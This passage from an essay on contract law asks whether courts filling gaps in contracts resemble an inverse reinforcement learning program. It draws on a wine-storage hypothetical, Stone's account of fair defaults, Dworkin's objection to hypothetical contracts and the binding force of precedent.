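In the wine case, suppose the generator scores 3 for intention and 1 for fairness, because the warehouse would have to provide it at the old fee. The warning scores 2 for intention and 3 for fairness. If judges give intention three times the weight of fairness, the generator wins by 10 to 9. If they weigh the two equally, the warning wins by 5 to 4. Past cases in which the same term was both fairer and closer to the parties' intentions would reveal little about these weights, so the program would need cases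 in which fairness and intention favored different terms.

Such a program might predict judgments well, but it would learn the reward function of the courts, since it would be observing judges. A judge who consulted it would find out what other judges tend to do, which is useful in a routine case but much less useful when the question is whether those judges have been right.

The same difficulty affects learning from commercial practice. If nearly every warehouse conceals that it has no generator, a program can learn from the data that concealment is normal, but not that it is fair. Speidel raises this problem for courts, which may find nothing better than "the morals of the marketplace" when they look for norms in the commercial context. He also complains that the *Restatement* leaves unclear whether the term to be supplied is a question of law or of fact. This question is basic for a learning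 program, because evidence about the community can settle a fact but may not settle what the law ought to be.

*The Emergence of Dynamic Contract Law* holds that the law should carry out the parties' objectives only under the conditions and constraints that a fully informed legislator would choose after considering morality, policy and experience. This is a more demanding target for a program to learn. The program could learn a lot about experience from data, such as how often power cuts spoil wine. But there is no record of this imaginary legislator's choices, so somebody would have to decide which real people's judgments are good evidence of them.

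### What is left of the broad claim

Even if a program could learn every relevant norm, version (a) of the identity claim would still fail, because it requires the two procedures to match at every stage. A court that relies on community standards uses different evidence from a program that observes the parties, and it answers a different question. Learning the norms would not support version (b), the shared inference step, either. That step concerns the aims that explain what the parties did, and a judge who follows the Liverpool case may never ask about them.

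It does help version (c), the broad claim that a court filling a gap is finding out what people value, if "people" can mean a whole community. But the claim is then more likely to be trivially true, because it also covers a legislature that surveys tenants before passing a housing law.

We could keep the claim from becoming empty by requiring that evidence about what people value could change the answer. Many decisions about gaps pass this test. For example, a judge applying section 204 should be open to evidence that the storage trade regards a warning as unnecessary. A rule that lawmakers chose only because it is simple fails the test, and so do many applications of settled law. Even if a survey showed that most council tenants would accept dark stairs in return for lower rent, a trial judge would still have to follow the House of Lords.

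On this version, (c) is often true when someone makes a rule and less often true the many later times courts apply it. That claim might be worth testing against the history of particular rules, but it is very different from the idea that a judge filling a gap is doing what an IRL program does.

### Who is entitled to decide what is fair?

In *Democratic Defaults* (2026), the legal scholar Stone raises a more fundamental objection to treating fairness as something for a court to learn. Stone argues that the parties have the moral authority to decide what is fair between them, as long as they do so together, in good faith and without violating anyone else's rights. People reasonably disagree about what justice requires, and sometimes there may be no single right answer. A contract is therefore the parties' attempt to settle that question for themselves, and it should remain open to revision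 as their understanding changes.

Stone therefore thinks a court filling a gap should look for a term that makes sense of the deal as a fair arrangement, rather than try to reproduce what the parties would have agreed to when they signed. If only one term does this, the court should imply it. If several do, the court should choose one that typical parties would accept, because this gives the actual parties a neutral starting point for working out something better. Economists often favour the same kind of default, but because it saves the cost of negotiating.

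On price, this is far from following the parties' likely bargain. Stone would let a court use the market price if the market is reasonably competitive, but would want the court to be more careful if one side has market power. In a town with a single cooled cellar, the going rate for a generator may only reflect how much the owner can charge without competition. Ben-Shahar's rule would let the warehouse benefit from its market power because it would have done so in the parties' own negotiations.

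Stone also explains why courts should fill some gaps and leave others open. In *Varney*, the employee's willingness to do the work seems to have depended on the "fair share" of profits that the contract failed to define. The court was therefore right not to invent a share, at least if the employer had acted in good faith. In *Oglebay*, the two companies had invested heavily in a long relationship and were plainly committed to continuing it at some reasonable price, so the court was right to set one. A program could help judge how committed the parties were, because that is a question about their aims.

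A program that shared Stone's reason for restraint would be harder to build. Stone wants judges to respect the parties' reasonable decisions even when the judge's own view of justice is better. Otherwise, the way to resolve moral doubt might be to hand every hard question to a small group of moral experts, which would not treat people as equals. The same objection applies to a program that predicts fair outcomes more accurately than anyone else, because its accuracy would not entitle it to decide.

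This is an argument about how courts ought to behave, and many don't behave that way. Vice Chancellor Will, for example, followed a Delaware precedent under which courts ask what the parties would have agreed to. The argument also requires a lot of the parties, as Stone acknowledges. A collector and a warehouse arguing over spoiled wine may have no interest in working out a shared idea of justice. And Stone still relies partly on learning, since courts are supposed to have learned what suits typical parties by seeing many disputes.

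### "You would have agreed"

Courts that do follow the hypothetical bargain must also explain why it binds anyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known version of this objection in a 1973 essay on John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice as the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make the owner sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because the owner would have accepted that price on Monday.

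Charny notes that Dworkin later made a similar objection to hypothetical bargains in law, and agrees that arguments for keeping promises don't easily extend to promises nobody made. The warehouse manager could likewise object that he might have agreed to a generator for an extra 80, but nobody offered him the 80.

The objection has less force against gap-filling than against the sale of the painting. The owner of the painting has no contract with the buyer, so a court can leave them alone. The collector and the warehouse do have a contract, and the wine has already spoiled. Whatever the court does, one of them will bear a loss under a rule that neither chose. Dworkin's argument still shows that "you would have agreed" cannot be the whole justification. The justification must also include the reasons the parties would have had for agreeing, such as the size of the joint surplus or the fairness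 of the term.

One defence of gap-filling relies on accuracy. If courts usually supply the terms that people would have written, people don't need to write them. Suppose a wrong term costs the parties 40 and writing their own costs 15. They do better to leave the term to the court if it makes a mistake less than 37.5% of the time. On this view, a court is justified in filling gaps because it does so accurately, and a more accurate program would have a stronger justification.

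The calculation gives people a reason to want courts that fill gaps accurately, but less reason to say that these particular parties agreed to have courts do so. They might have delegated the decision to the court, but Stone points out that this is plausible only if they knew that courts fill gaps and could have opted out. Many people who sign contracts don't know that courts do this. Lower costs may still justify filling gaps in their contracts, but only as a general policy that nobody consented to.

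### An estimate that nobody has to obey

Accuracy also doesn't explain why a judgment binds the parties. Suppose a legal forecaster had correctly predicted in 1975 that the House of Lords would recognise the landlord's duty in the Liverpool case. The council could still have ignored the forecast. The Court of Appeal had reached the opposite conclusion, which the Lords later rejected, but its decision would have bound the Irwins if they had not appealed.

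Appeal courts also review more than the accuracy of the judge's estimate. They may find that the judge applied the wrong legal test, even if the judge was right about what the parties wanted. The judge's reasons make this possible by giving the losing side something specific to challenge. A program can also produce reasons, but they serve this purpose only if somebody has the power to review them and change the result.

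Precedent makes the difference larger. When a program receives better data, its designer can update the estimate the same day. A trial judge with strong evidence that the House of Lords misunderstood landlords and tenants must still apply its decision until a higher court or Parliament changes the law. This can preserve mistakes, but it also lets people who have never been to court find out what their legal position is and write their contracts accordingly.

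A machine could still have such authority. Parties might name a language model in their contract and promise to accept its answer, or a legislature might set up an automated tribunal with a right of appeal. But without the promise or the statute, the model's answers would bind nobody, however accurate they became as it learned more about what people want.

This difference counts against version (a) of the identity claim, which covers how the answer is used as well as how someone reaches it. Versions (b) and (c) are about finding things out, so they can still hold. Parties can also change a binding answer. Speidel points out that they remain free to replace a term the court has supplied under section 204 with one of their own. If a judge orders the warehouse to install a generator, the collector can still accept a lower fee and some insurance instead. But the warehouse would then be buying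 back a right that no estimate of the parties' preferences could have created.
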